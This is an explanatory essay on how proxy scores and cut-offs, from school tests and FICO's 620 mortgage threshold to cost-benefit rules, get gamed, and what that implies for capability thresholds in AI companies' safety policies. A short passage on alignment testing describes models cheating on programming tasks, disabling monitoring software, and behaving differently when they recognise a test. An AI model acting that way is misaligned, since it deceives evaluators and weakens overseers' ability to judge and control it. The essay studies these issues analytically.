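# What the histories of school tests, credit scores, criminal risk scores and GDP imply for AI capability metrics

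## Scores, thresholds and why institutions trust them

AI capability metrics are numbers that summarize or stand in for what an AI model can do, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly, the length of the programming jobs it can finish, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers first compiled these numbers to compare models. AI companies have since written some of them into their safety policies, legislators have written others into law, and people who want AI development to slow down have proposed limits based on them. Depending on these numbers, a company may have to notify a regulator, add safeguards or stop.

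Other institutions have relied on numbers of this kind for much longer. Lenders use credit scores, school systems use standardized tests, judges consult scores that predict reoffending, and the European Union limits its members' debt and deficits as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year). People have gamed all four, disputed them, and revised or partly withdrawn them.

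### The parts of a decision score

Nursery staff who check children for fever want to know whether a child has an infection that the others could catch. That is the construct, the quality they would measure if they could. They measure body temperature instead, so temperature is the proxy, and the thermometer reading, say 38.2°C, is the score. A cut-off is a value at which people start to treat the child differently, such as the 37.8°C above which a parent chooses to keep a child at home. A policy trigger is a cut-off built into a rule, such as the nursery's written rule that any child at 38°C or more must go home. Crossing it has a consequence whatever the staff think of the particular child.

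Construct validity is the degree to which the reading supports the conclusion about infection. It is moderate here, because some children have a fever after a vaccination without being infectious, while others spread chickenpox for a day or two before they look ill. A more accurate thermometer would prevent neither mistake, because temperature is an imperfect sign of infectiousness. The rule also gives people a reason to lower the reading. A parent who needs to get to work can give the child paracetamol, which brings the temperature below 38°C but leaves the child just as infectious.

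### Tests of AI models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be thousands of multiple-choice questions, or faults in real software that the model must repair, with automatic checks of whether each repair works. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Dangerous-capability evaluations have the narrower purpose of judging whether a model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. Evaluators may ask the model laboratory questions, have it try to break into a simulated network, or compare how well novices do with and without its help. These evaluations measure proxies, because it would be irresponsible to run the conclusive test of letting a malicious person try to cause harm with the model.

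Benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, while alignment tests examine what it does when it has a choice and whether that matches its developer's intentions. A tester might give the model a programming job in which cheating is easier than doing the work, or an opening to disable the software that monitors it, and count how often it takes the opportunity. Results on capability are poor evidence about alignment, and vice versa, because a highly capable model may behave well and a weak one badly. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently than it would in ordinary use.

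### Why officials adopt fixed rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter gave an influential account of why institutions bind themselves to numbers. He argued that they do so largely because their position is weak. Experts whose position is secure prefer to use their judgement and resist attempts to reduce it to a formula. Victorian actuaries, for instance, told Parliament that no fixed set of calculations could show whether a life insurance company was sound. Officials whom the public or rival bodies suspect of favouritism cannot rely on their judgement so easily. If they declare a project worth building, opponents ask who stands to gain. A calculation under published rules is easier to defend, because anyone who follows the rules should reach the same answer, and the official's own preferences seem not to affect it.

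Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, the branch of the army that builds dams, levees and harbours. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to assess the potential of all the country's major river basins for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control. Over the next decade the engineers wrote many reports that relied on some counting of costs and benefits, according to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). Congress made the comparison compulsory in the Flood Control Act of 1936 by stating that the federal government should take part in a project if the benefits, to whomever they went, exceeded the estimated costs, so a ratio of benefits to costs above one became the threshold for federal involvement. Porter has called the act a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits", which included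 trading votes for public works in one another's districts.

A legal requirement to compare costs and benefits did not settle how to do it. In the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter reports that early in the twentieth century outsiders usually accepted the Corps' numbers on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. That changed around 1940, when utility companies and railroads, which stood to lose business to public dams and waterways, attacked the figures. The Corps then fell into a bitter conflict with the Department of Agriculture and with the Bureau of Reclamation, a rival builder of dams. The agencies tried to negotiate a common method, and when that failed they had to look to economic theory for a justification. Porter (2007) points out in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*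 that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists joined in, and that its impersonal form suited the political situation that had created the demand for it.

Congress has relied on benefit and cost figures for Corps projects since 1936, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*, and the assumptions behind those figures are still central to what the Corps builds. One of these assumptions is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future benefits. At 3 per cent, a million dollars of flood damage avoided fifty years from now counts as about $228,000 today. At 7 per cent, it counts as about $34,000. The choice of rate alone will determine whether some dams pass, so the fixed rule still leaves a good deal of judgement in the selection of inputs.

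Porter's history is more about whether people accept numbers than whether the numbers are accurate. A number has legitimacy when the people who make a decision, and the people who have to live with it, accept the number as sufficient grounds for deciding. The less they ask for further reasons, the more legitimacy it has. The Corps' figures lost some legitimacy around 1940 because powerful opponents had appeared, not because the engineers' calculations had got worse. A number can also have legitimacy without construct validity, since a poor proxy may go unchallenged for years if nobody with any power has a reason to attack it.

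### Putting unlike things on one scale

An analyst comparing a dam's costs with its benefits has to express barge traffic, electricity, flood protection and the loss of a valley in dollars. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Espeland and Stevens call this commensuration, "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". It makes large decisions manageable by discarding information. A reader who sees only the total in dollars cannot tell whether the dam would protect a warehouse or a school. Espeland and Stevens also treat commensuration as a form of power, because whoever sets the scale decides what counts and how much.

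People sometimes refuse to have what they value measured on a common scale. *The Struggle for Water* (Espeland, 1998) describes the Yavapai community at Fort McDowell in Arizona, whose land the proposed Orme Dam would have flooded. The Yavapai turned down the government's offer of compensation because, they said, the land was part of who they were and had no price. A cost-benefit analysis cannot account for this objection by giving the land a higher value, because the Yavapai objected to pricing it at all. A milder version of the problem arises whenever someone averages a model's results in coding, mathematics and biology into one index, since choosing the weights means deciding how much of one skill makes up for a lack of another.

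A common scale also changes the behaviour of the people it measures, an effect that Espeland and Michael Sauder call reactivity. Their 2007 paper "Rankings and Reactivity" examined how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high admission-test scores, which counted in the ranking. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes whose students the magazine left out of its figures, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs in order to report them as employed. Espeland and Sauder also found that the rankings could be self-fulfilling. Applicants chose schools partly by rank, so a school that slipped a few places for trivial reasons could attract weaker applicants the next year and come to deserve its lower position.

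Some of what schools did was a real change rather than trickery, such as spending more on recruiting strong students, though perhaps at the expense of applicants who needed the money more. Espeland and Sauder later wrote a book on the subject, *Engines of Anxiety*. *How law school rankings change legal education*, a review of the book for the American Association of University Professors, describes its picture of the ranking process, and of what law schools do to cater to it, as fairly grim.

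### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists had stated the general problem in the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, came to it through monetary policy, as he recounts in a short retrospective, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks wanted an intermediate target that would help them control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a boom and bust in property would probably have weakened them anyway, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

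Goodhart intended the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who collected early statements of the law, cites a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the central bank restrains one kind of deposit, commercial banks invent another that serves the same purpose but isn't counted in the statistic. Later users of the law often miss Goodhart's further point that authorities that have set a target want to show they have met it, and may ignore manipulation by those they regulate.

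The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre traces the idea behind it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. It differs in substance from Goodhart's own version, which was about the relationship between a quantity the authorities could steer and another they cared about. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that the law therefore applies to proxies and is no case against targets in general. A thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Davies advises targeting the thing itself. This is sound for something people can observe, such as smallpox cases, but helps little with a model's capacity to help build a weapon,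 which nobody can observe. Davies also grants that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

The psychologist Donald Campbell addressed that wider problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974. The paper states what he called two pessimistic laws. The first is that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". The second is that the same use makes the indicator more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

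Police work is an example of both. Officials in some places judged police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell describes officers who recorded complaints only after solving them, which corrupted the indicator. Plea bargaining then corrupted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught pupils the answers to items on the final test, and argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal.

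Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In his best example, Chicago took elaborate precautions against fraud in its elections and very few in its census, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. The comparison suggests that stakes matter more than safeguards, but it covers only one city and relies on an impression of public trust, without measuring error in either count. Neither Campbell nor Goodhart offered a way to predict how fast or how far a given number will deteriorate.

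### Four ways a proxy fails

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to treat as one. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and who accepts anything that scores at or above some threshold.

The simplest failure, which they call regressional, needs no bad behaviour by anyone. Suppose a college tests its applicants and each score is true ability plus luck. Set the average of both at zero, and let ability and luck be independent and follow the same bell curve, with a variance of one. For an applicant with score *m*,

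expected ability = *m* × (variance of ability) ÷ (variance of ability + variance of luck) = *m* × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = *m* ÷ 2.

An applicant who scores two units above average is therefore likely to be only about one unit above average in ability. Ability and luck vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the high score. If the applicant sat a second test, with fresh luck, the expected score would be one. Roughly one in thirteen applicants who score exactly two are below average in ability. The gap between score and expected ability grows with the score, from one unit at a score of two to two units at a score of four. A better test narrows the gap. With a quarter as much variance from luck, the expected ability at a score of two rises to 1.6, but Manheim and Garrabrant stress that some gap remains with any inexact measure.

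Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so people who rely on the link between readings and storm damage in ordinary weather would underestimate the damage from a hurricane. The same failure happens when analysts fit a simple formula to a narrow range of cases and the terms they left out become large outside that range.

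In causal failure, the regulator's action breaks the link between a measure and what it is used to predict. If an engineer uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills and builds many in one spot, they slow the wind there and make the map wrong. Teaching test-taking technique can have a similar effect. Pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils have better technique than others. After a teacher drills them in technique, a score on one test predicts the score on the other less well.

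The last failure is adversarial, meaning that other people cause it by pursuing their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here. Someone who knows which metric the regulator will use can exploit it without changing any scores. For example, a coaching firm might work out which applicants a flawed test overrates and sign up only those, so that a college that chooses high scorers fills up with the firm's clients. In the other version, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

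The four often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, taking a child's temperature three times will average out the thermometer's errors, but it won't show whether paracetamol has lowered the temperature.

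## Credit scores: how an advisory number became a cut-off

In the mid-twentieth century, an American who wanted to borrow money usually had to convince a loan officer, who read the application, asked questions and assessed the applicant's character. Loan officers relied on judgement, as Porter's Victorian actuaries did, and rarely had to explain it. Two officers could reach opposite decisions about the same person. An officer who disliked lending to women or black applicants could turn them away without giving a reason.

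In the late 1950s a small Californian firm, Fair, Isaac and Company, began to sell finance companies a scorecard, a printed card that assigned points to each answer on the application form. A clerk added up the points and compared the total with a pass mark, which the credit manager set and could move to take on more or less risk. The sociologist Martha Poon traces the scorecard's later history in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (2009).

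### The arithmetic of a scorecard

To make a scorecard, an analyst takes a sample of old loans, separates the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, and looks for characteristics that are more common in one group. The calculation uses odds, meaning the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Suppose that the odds in the sample are 10 to 1, that the analyst gives 620 points to an applicant with those odds, and that every 20 points double them. Then

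score = 620 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 10).

If 60 per cent of the repayers owned their homes but only 30 per cent of the defaulters did, home ownership doubles the odds of repayment and adds 20 points. Renters made up 40 per cent of the repayers and 70 per cent of the defaulters, so renting multiplies the odds by about 0.57 and subtracts 16 points. Adding points therefore multiplies the odds, and a clerk can do it without knowing any statistics. In practice analysts estimate all the points together, because characteristics overlap. Homeowners also tend to have had the same bank account for years, so a card that gave full points for both would count much of the same evidence twice.

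| Score | Odds of repayment | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5 to 1 | 16.7% |
| 619 | 9.7 to 1 | 9.4% |
| 620 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 640 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |

Twenty points make a large difference on this scale, but one point changes the odds of default by only about 3.5 per cent. A thousand borrowers at 619 would have about three more defaults than a thousand at 620. The risk changes no more abruptly at 620 than at 611 or 633, and the same is true of any cut-off on a smooth scale, including the limits on training compute in AI laws.

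A lender may still have a good reason to set its pass mark there. If one default costs as much as ten good loans earn, the lender breaks even at odds of 10 to 1. But the best pass mark depends on the lender's costs, so it will differ between lenders and change when interest rates or house prices do.

### Legal standing and a general score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, gave statistical scoring a recognized place in law. A scoring system qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if its makers compared creditworthy applicants with uncreditworthy ones, used accepted statistical methods, and regularly check that it still predicts creditworthiness. Regulation B classes every other method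 as judgmental. A qualifying system may use an applicant's age as a predictor, provided that it doesn't count old age against anyone, while a loan officer has much less freedom to consider age. The law didn't require lenders to use scores, but it gave those accused of prejudice a recognized method to cite in their defense, the kind of protection that Porter thought officials sought in numbers.

Each early scorecard was built for one lender's customers. In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced a general score that any lender could buy, now known as the FICO score. It was calculated from the files of the credit bureaus, the companies that collect records of people's borrowing and repayment. The score ranks people by the probability that they will have a credit problem in the next two years, from a single missed payment to bankruptcy. It ignores income and assets because, Poon explains, the bureaus found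 that information too expensive to obtain and keep up to date. The score was thus a rather distant proxy for what mortgage lenders wanted to know, which was whether someone would keep up payments for up to thirty years. Researchers at one large mortgage buyer found in 1993 that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter three to five years out.

### Freddie Mac's letter

That buyer was Freddie Mac. The US government set up Freddie Mac and its larger rival, Fannie Mae, to buy mortgages from lenders so that the lenders have money for new ones. Through a process called securitization, the two companies turn most of these mortgages into securities, which entitle investors to a share of the borrowers' payments. Before they used credit scores, they relied on thick rulebooks to control the quality of the mortgages they bought, but lenders interpreted the rules differently. Mortgage brokers,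 who earned commission on each loan, could also improve the paperwork. They combined reports from several credit bureaus into one and could "cleanse" it by correcting entries by hand. Poon concludes that Freddie Mac wanted credit information in a form that brokers could not alter, so the score came into the mortgage business partly as a defence against gaming.

In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders about how to use FICO scores. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, trace the cut-offs in American mortgage lending to guidance of this kind. They report that the letter set out three levels of scrutiny. For scores above 660, a basic review of the file was enough. For scores between 620 and 660, the lender was to examine the applicant's whole credit history. For scores below 620, the lender was to be "cautious", review everything in particular detail and, unless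 there were extenuating circumstances, treat the score as a strong sign that the applicant was not willing enough to repay. Fannie Mae adopted the same thresholds within months. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that Fannie Mae had little choice, because lenders were sending it the loans that Freddie Mac had rejected.

Both agencies had evidence for the guidance. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with scores below 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those above 660. Fannie Mae found that the small group at 620 or less accounted for about half of all eventual defaults. These comparisons between broad groups show that the score is informative about risk, but they aren't evidence that a borrower at 619 is riskier than one at 620.

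Neither agency refused to buy loans below 620. Fannie Mae told lenders in 1997 that it had no minimum score, and it introduced one only in 2008. But lenders had reasons to treat 620 as more than advice. Their contracts required them to follow the agencies' guidance, and an agency could stop buying from those that didn't. The agencies also built the 620 threshold into the software that most lenders used to assess applications. The programs calculated risk as a smooth function of the score and then applied overrides to certain groups, such as everyone below 620. A borrower at 620 was therefore noticeably more likely than a similar one at 619 to be rated "approve". The alternative was "refer", which left the decision to the lender, who then had to spend money on collecting more documents, perhaps holding an interview, and reviewing the application.

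The agencies' cut-off of 620 spread to mortgages that were too big for them to buy. Roughly as many Americans have a score of 619 as 620, but in a large sample of these mortgages from 2003 to 2007, Bubb and Kaufman counted 1,530 loans at 619 and 3,238 at 620.

### A market for low scores

Credit-rating agencies helped credit scores spread. Standard & Poor's, which grades securities for investors, worked with Freddie Mac on software for riskier loans and then checked other companies' programs against its own standards. In 1998 only half of prime mortgages and 30 per cent of non-prime ones had a credit score in their data, but by 2003 nearly all did.

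Poon argues that this made large-scale subprime lending possible. Under the old rulebooks, lenders sorted applicants into those who deserved credit and those who didn't. Letter grades for the second group meant little, because one lender's A- could look like another's B. A score put people below the line on the same fine scale as people above it. Lenders could then offer someone with a score of 590 a loan priced for that risk, and an investor in another country could compare thousands of such loans without knowing anything else about the borrowers. Freddie Mac had meant 660 as a soft standard for prime loans, but it became the boundary of a separate subprime business, which grew from $65 billion of lending in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005.

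Her account rests on documents and interviews with people from the industry, and it cannot show how much of that growth would have happened without scores, since low interest rates and rising house prices also encouraged it. But she establishes that investors used a number in a way its sponsors had not intended, and that they could do so because everyone had agreed on what the number meant.

### More defaults just above the line

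If lenders treat people on either side of a cut-off differently, researchers can compare the two groups to learn what the treatment does. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues made this comparison in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), using more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold to investors. They concentrated on low-documentation loans, where a lender's own enquiries matter most because borrowers supplied little or no proof of income.

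There were about twice as many such loans just above 620 as just below it. Borrowers on the two sides paid similar interest rates, borrowed similar shares of the value of their homes and lived in similar neighbourhoods. Yet Keys and colleagues found that borrowers just above 620 were 10 to 25 per cent more likely to default within two years, when their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. The average default rate was about 5 per cent, so the difference was 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Borrowers probably had not raised their scores deliberately to get above 620, because short of fraud it takes three to six months to raise a score, and it is hard to aim at a particular number.

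Keys and colleagues attribute the difference to securitization. Investors were more willing to buy loans at 620 or above, so a lender that made one expected to sell it soon, along with the risk, and checked the borrower less carefully. At 619, the lender was more likely to have to keep the loan. Georgia and New Jersey provided a further test. When they passed strict laws against predatory lending, rating agencies grew reluctant to handle loans from those states, and the differences at 620 shrank. The differences returned after the states relaxed the laws.

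Bubb and Kaufman agree that lenders checked less above 620 but think they were following Freddie Mac's instructions. They show with a small model that such a cut-off can be sensible even though risk does not jump there. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant will default and repay nothing, *s* the chance that an investigation exposes such a person, and *c* the cost of investigating as a fraction of the loan. Investigating saves *p* × *s* of the loan on average, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *s*. If an investigation costs 1 per cent of the loan and exposes one defaulter in ten, the lender should investigate applicants whose risk is above 10 per cent and lend to the rest without investigating. Among applicants just above 10 per cent risk, investigation removes a tenth of the defaulters, and the default rate among those who get loans falls to about 9.1 per cent.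 Applicants just below that line are slightly safer, but their default rate as borrowers is higher, at about 10 per cent, because the lender did not investigate them.

The share of loans that lenders sold should jump at 620 if securitization caused the lax checks, but not under the other explanation. Keys and colleagues could not calculate that share because they had data only on sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman's data also covered loans that lenders had kept. In the 2011 version of their article, for loans small enough for the agencies to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2 per cent, while the share sold fell by 0.6 points. Defaults also jumped at 660, again with no rise in sales. Bubb and Kaufman also object that the laws in Georgia and New Jersey restricted risky lending directly, so the changes there don't isolate the effect of securitization.

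Keys, Seru and Vig replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), which added prime loans and loans that banks had kept. They argued that for low-documentation subprime loans, securitization had affected lenders' checks through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman think it is a mistake to focus on those loans, because asking for documents is part of checking a borrower and lenders asked for fewer of them above 620. The 1995 letter told lenders how carefully to check, which makes the simpler explanation convincing for the mortgage market as a whole, though securitization may have added to the effect in the subprime part. On either explanation, the 620 cut-off created a difference in defaults that borrowers' scores did not predict.

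### Models that failed once lenders relied on them

A credit score's accuracy can depend on other checks that lenders make. Suppose that, of a hundred applicants with the same low score, twenty would default. A loan officer identifies ten of the twenty by questioning the applicants, and the lender refuses them. Of the ninety who get loans, ten default, or 11 per cent, and a statistician who studies those loans will conclude that this score carries an 11 per cent risk. If the lender then relies on the score alone and approves everyone who has it, the default rate among similar applicants will rise to 20 per cent.

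Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that subprime lenders gathered less of the information that investors would not see. Investors who bought loans saw only what the lender reported, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house). The lender therefore had no reason to spend money on finding out, for example, that a borrower was about to lose a job. In the 2009 version of the paper, Rajan and colleagues found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3 per cent of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006, which means that lenders were considering much less other information when they priced loans.

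They then fitted a statistical model of default to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and applied it to later ones. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitization increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small deposits and little documentation, the people a loan officer would have learned most about by making enquiries. When they fitted the model to the earliest loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before lenders' behaviour had changed much, the errors averaged about zero.

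Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation, because borrowers who get into difficulty can no longer sell up and repay. Rajan and colleagues allowed for price changes and repeatedly re-estimated the model on more recent loans, but about half of the error remained. The model had also predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. So house prices probably explain much of the failure, but not all of it. A chart by Fair Isaac that Poon reproduced in a later article shows borrowers with the same FICO score defaulting more often in 2007 than in 2005, and its caption attributes the difference to economic conditions. Whatever the causes, a score of 620 gave a borrower's place in a ranking rather than a fixed level of risk, and the risk at that score could double while the cut-offs stayed the same.

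### Borrowed account histories

Borrowers found a way to game the score. A cardholder can add an authorized user, who can use the card but is not liable for the debt. Bureaus copy the card's history into that person's file, and FICO scores counted it. This helped people with no accounts of their own, especially wives whose husbands held the family's cards. Regulation B requires lenders that report an account to the bureaus to show a spouse's use of it. In the 2000s companies began to sell places on strangers' accounts. For a fee, someone with an old card and a perfect record would add a customer, who never received the card but whose file gained years of on-time payments.

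Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next score would ignore authorized-user accounts. That would have stopped the trade in rented accounts, but it would also have lowered the scores of real spouses, which raised doubts about whether the change complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2008 the company said that the new score would count authorized-user accounts after all, but limit the benefit of rented ones. It did not publish the method because sellers could have used the details to get around it.

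Lenders who dealt with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not benefit from the repair. According to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026), the agencies had relied on classic FICO scores since the late 1990s. They kept using them after the new score came out, because replacing the version would have meant changing software, prices and investors' models all at once. A version that people have learned to game is harder to replace when the score is widely used.

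### Rights to see, correct and challenge

Americans could challenge their credit files before they could see their scores. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave them a right to know what a bureau held about them and to dispute mistakes. The bureau has to investigate, now usually within thirty days, and delete what it can't verify. Under the equal-credit rules, a lender that refuses an application must name the main factors, such as late payments or too much debt, if the applicant asks. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

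The score stayed confidential for longer. According to Poon, consumers discovered it when brokers began telling people it was why they had been rejected. In 2000, California gave its residents a right to know their scores, and Fair Isaac hastily set up a website that sold people their own. Congress created a national right in 2003. Some states have since banned most employers from using credit checks.

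These rights help people whose files contain errors, but they do little for someone with an accurate file and a score of 619, who has no right to challenge the cut-off.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. A German who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the weights secret. On a narrow reading, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, because the bank had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied a number.

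The EU Court of Justice rejected that reading in December 2023 (case C-634/21), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also found that a narrow reading would leave a gap, because the bank usually cannot explain the score and the bureau would have no duty to. Such a bureau needs one of the justifications that Article 22 allows, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorizes the practice. Safeguards are also required, and where the justification is consent, they include the right to human review of the decision. The legal status of an advisory number therefore depends on how its users treat it. The court did not specify how much weight is too much, and a lender that can show its staff often depart from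 the score may still fall outside the ruling.

### A rival score

Competition to supply the score reached the mortgage agencies later. A 2018 law required their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for approving alternatives to FICO. Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* records that the FHFA announced in July 2025 that lenders would be able to use VantageScore 4.0, from a company founded by the three big credit bureaus. Four months later the agencies were still not accepting it. Lenders were waiting for tables showing how much a loan at each VantageScore would cost them, according to Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025).

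The agencies announced a trial with 21 lenders in April 2026, and the FHFA opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders in September (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). Adoption has been quick. In September, 37 per cent of applications in Fannie Mae's system included a VantageScore (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). By late November, the score had more than a fifth of the mortgage securitization market (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

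Competition may make scores cheaper, but it also gives lenders a choice of numbers. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reported in September that the agencies now use the same prices for both scores. The two formulas weigh a credit file differently, so one borrower can have 612 on one and 631 on the other, and a lender that sees both has a reason to submit the higher. Lenders have traditionally had to obtain reports from all three credit bureaus, and some want to use two. Analysts at Bank of America Securities calculate that this would raise borrowers' scores under either formula, according to *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026). Some borrowers would then cross a cut-off without having done anything to improve their credit.

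## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Freddie Mac used cut-offs to tell other companies how carefully to check a borrower. Several AI companies have written cut-offs for themselves, as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place or stop developing or releasing the model. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, the company might have to block requests for such help and protect the model's weights from criminals. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy without the safeguards.

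People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on a commitment of this kind. Those who expect such models in twenty years give up little by accepting precautions that start only when the models arrive, and those who expect them next year get the precautions in time. But both groups need a way to tell when a model has reached the stated level.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first company to adopt it, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had such policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the institute GovAI.

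### How three companies built the trigger

Each policy describes dangerous abilities in words and relies on dangerous-capability evaluations to show when a model is approaching them. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model and, at the next level, "Critical", during development too. Google DeepMind calls its equivalents critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds on its tests that a model should reach before it reaches the critical level.

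Companies test only at intervals, so they need a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy expressed the margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method improves a model as much as doubling the training compute would have, effective compute doubles. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase, and wanted its tests to flag any model with at least a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. Effective compute just below that level could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be only two-thirds (4 ÷ 6) of the dangerous amount. In their first frameworks, OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase, a spread which suggests that the companies were largely guessing.

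Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safely below a threshold. Before releasing a model, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, subject to the board. Google DeepMind gives the task to internal councils. At each company, people with an interest in releasing the model also judge whether it has reached the threshold, whereas a mortgage lender could not calculate its applicants' credit scores itself.

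### From a safety margin to a burden of proof

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models at the time needed ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need ASL-3. In its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, the company said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

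A year later Anthropic listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because the company's methods could not confidently predict a margin. The revision of October 2024 removed the margin. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the revision also removed the tests the company had specified in advance and doubled the longest allowed interval between full assessments from three months to six.

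Anthropic at first required stronger safeguards once a model passed specified tests. It then shifted the burden of proof, requiring the safeguards unless the company could make a convincing case that the model was still far from the threshold. To make that case, Anthropic had to identify the likely routes to harm and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests.

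In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model might help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards included classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with its ChatGPT agent.

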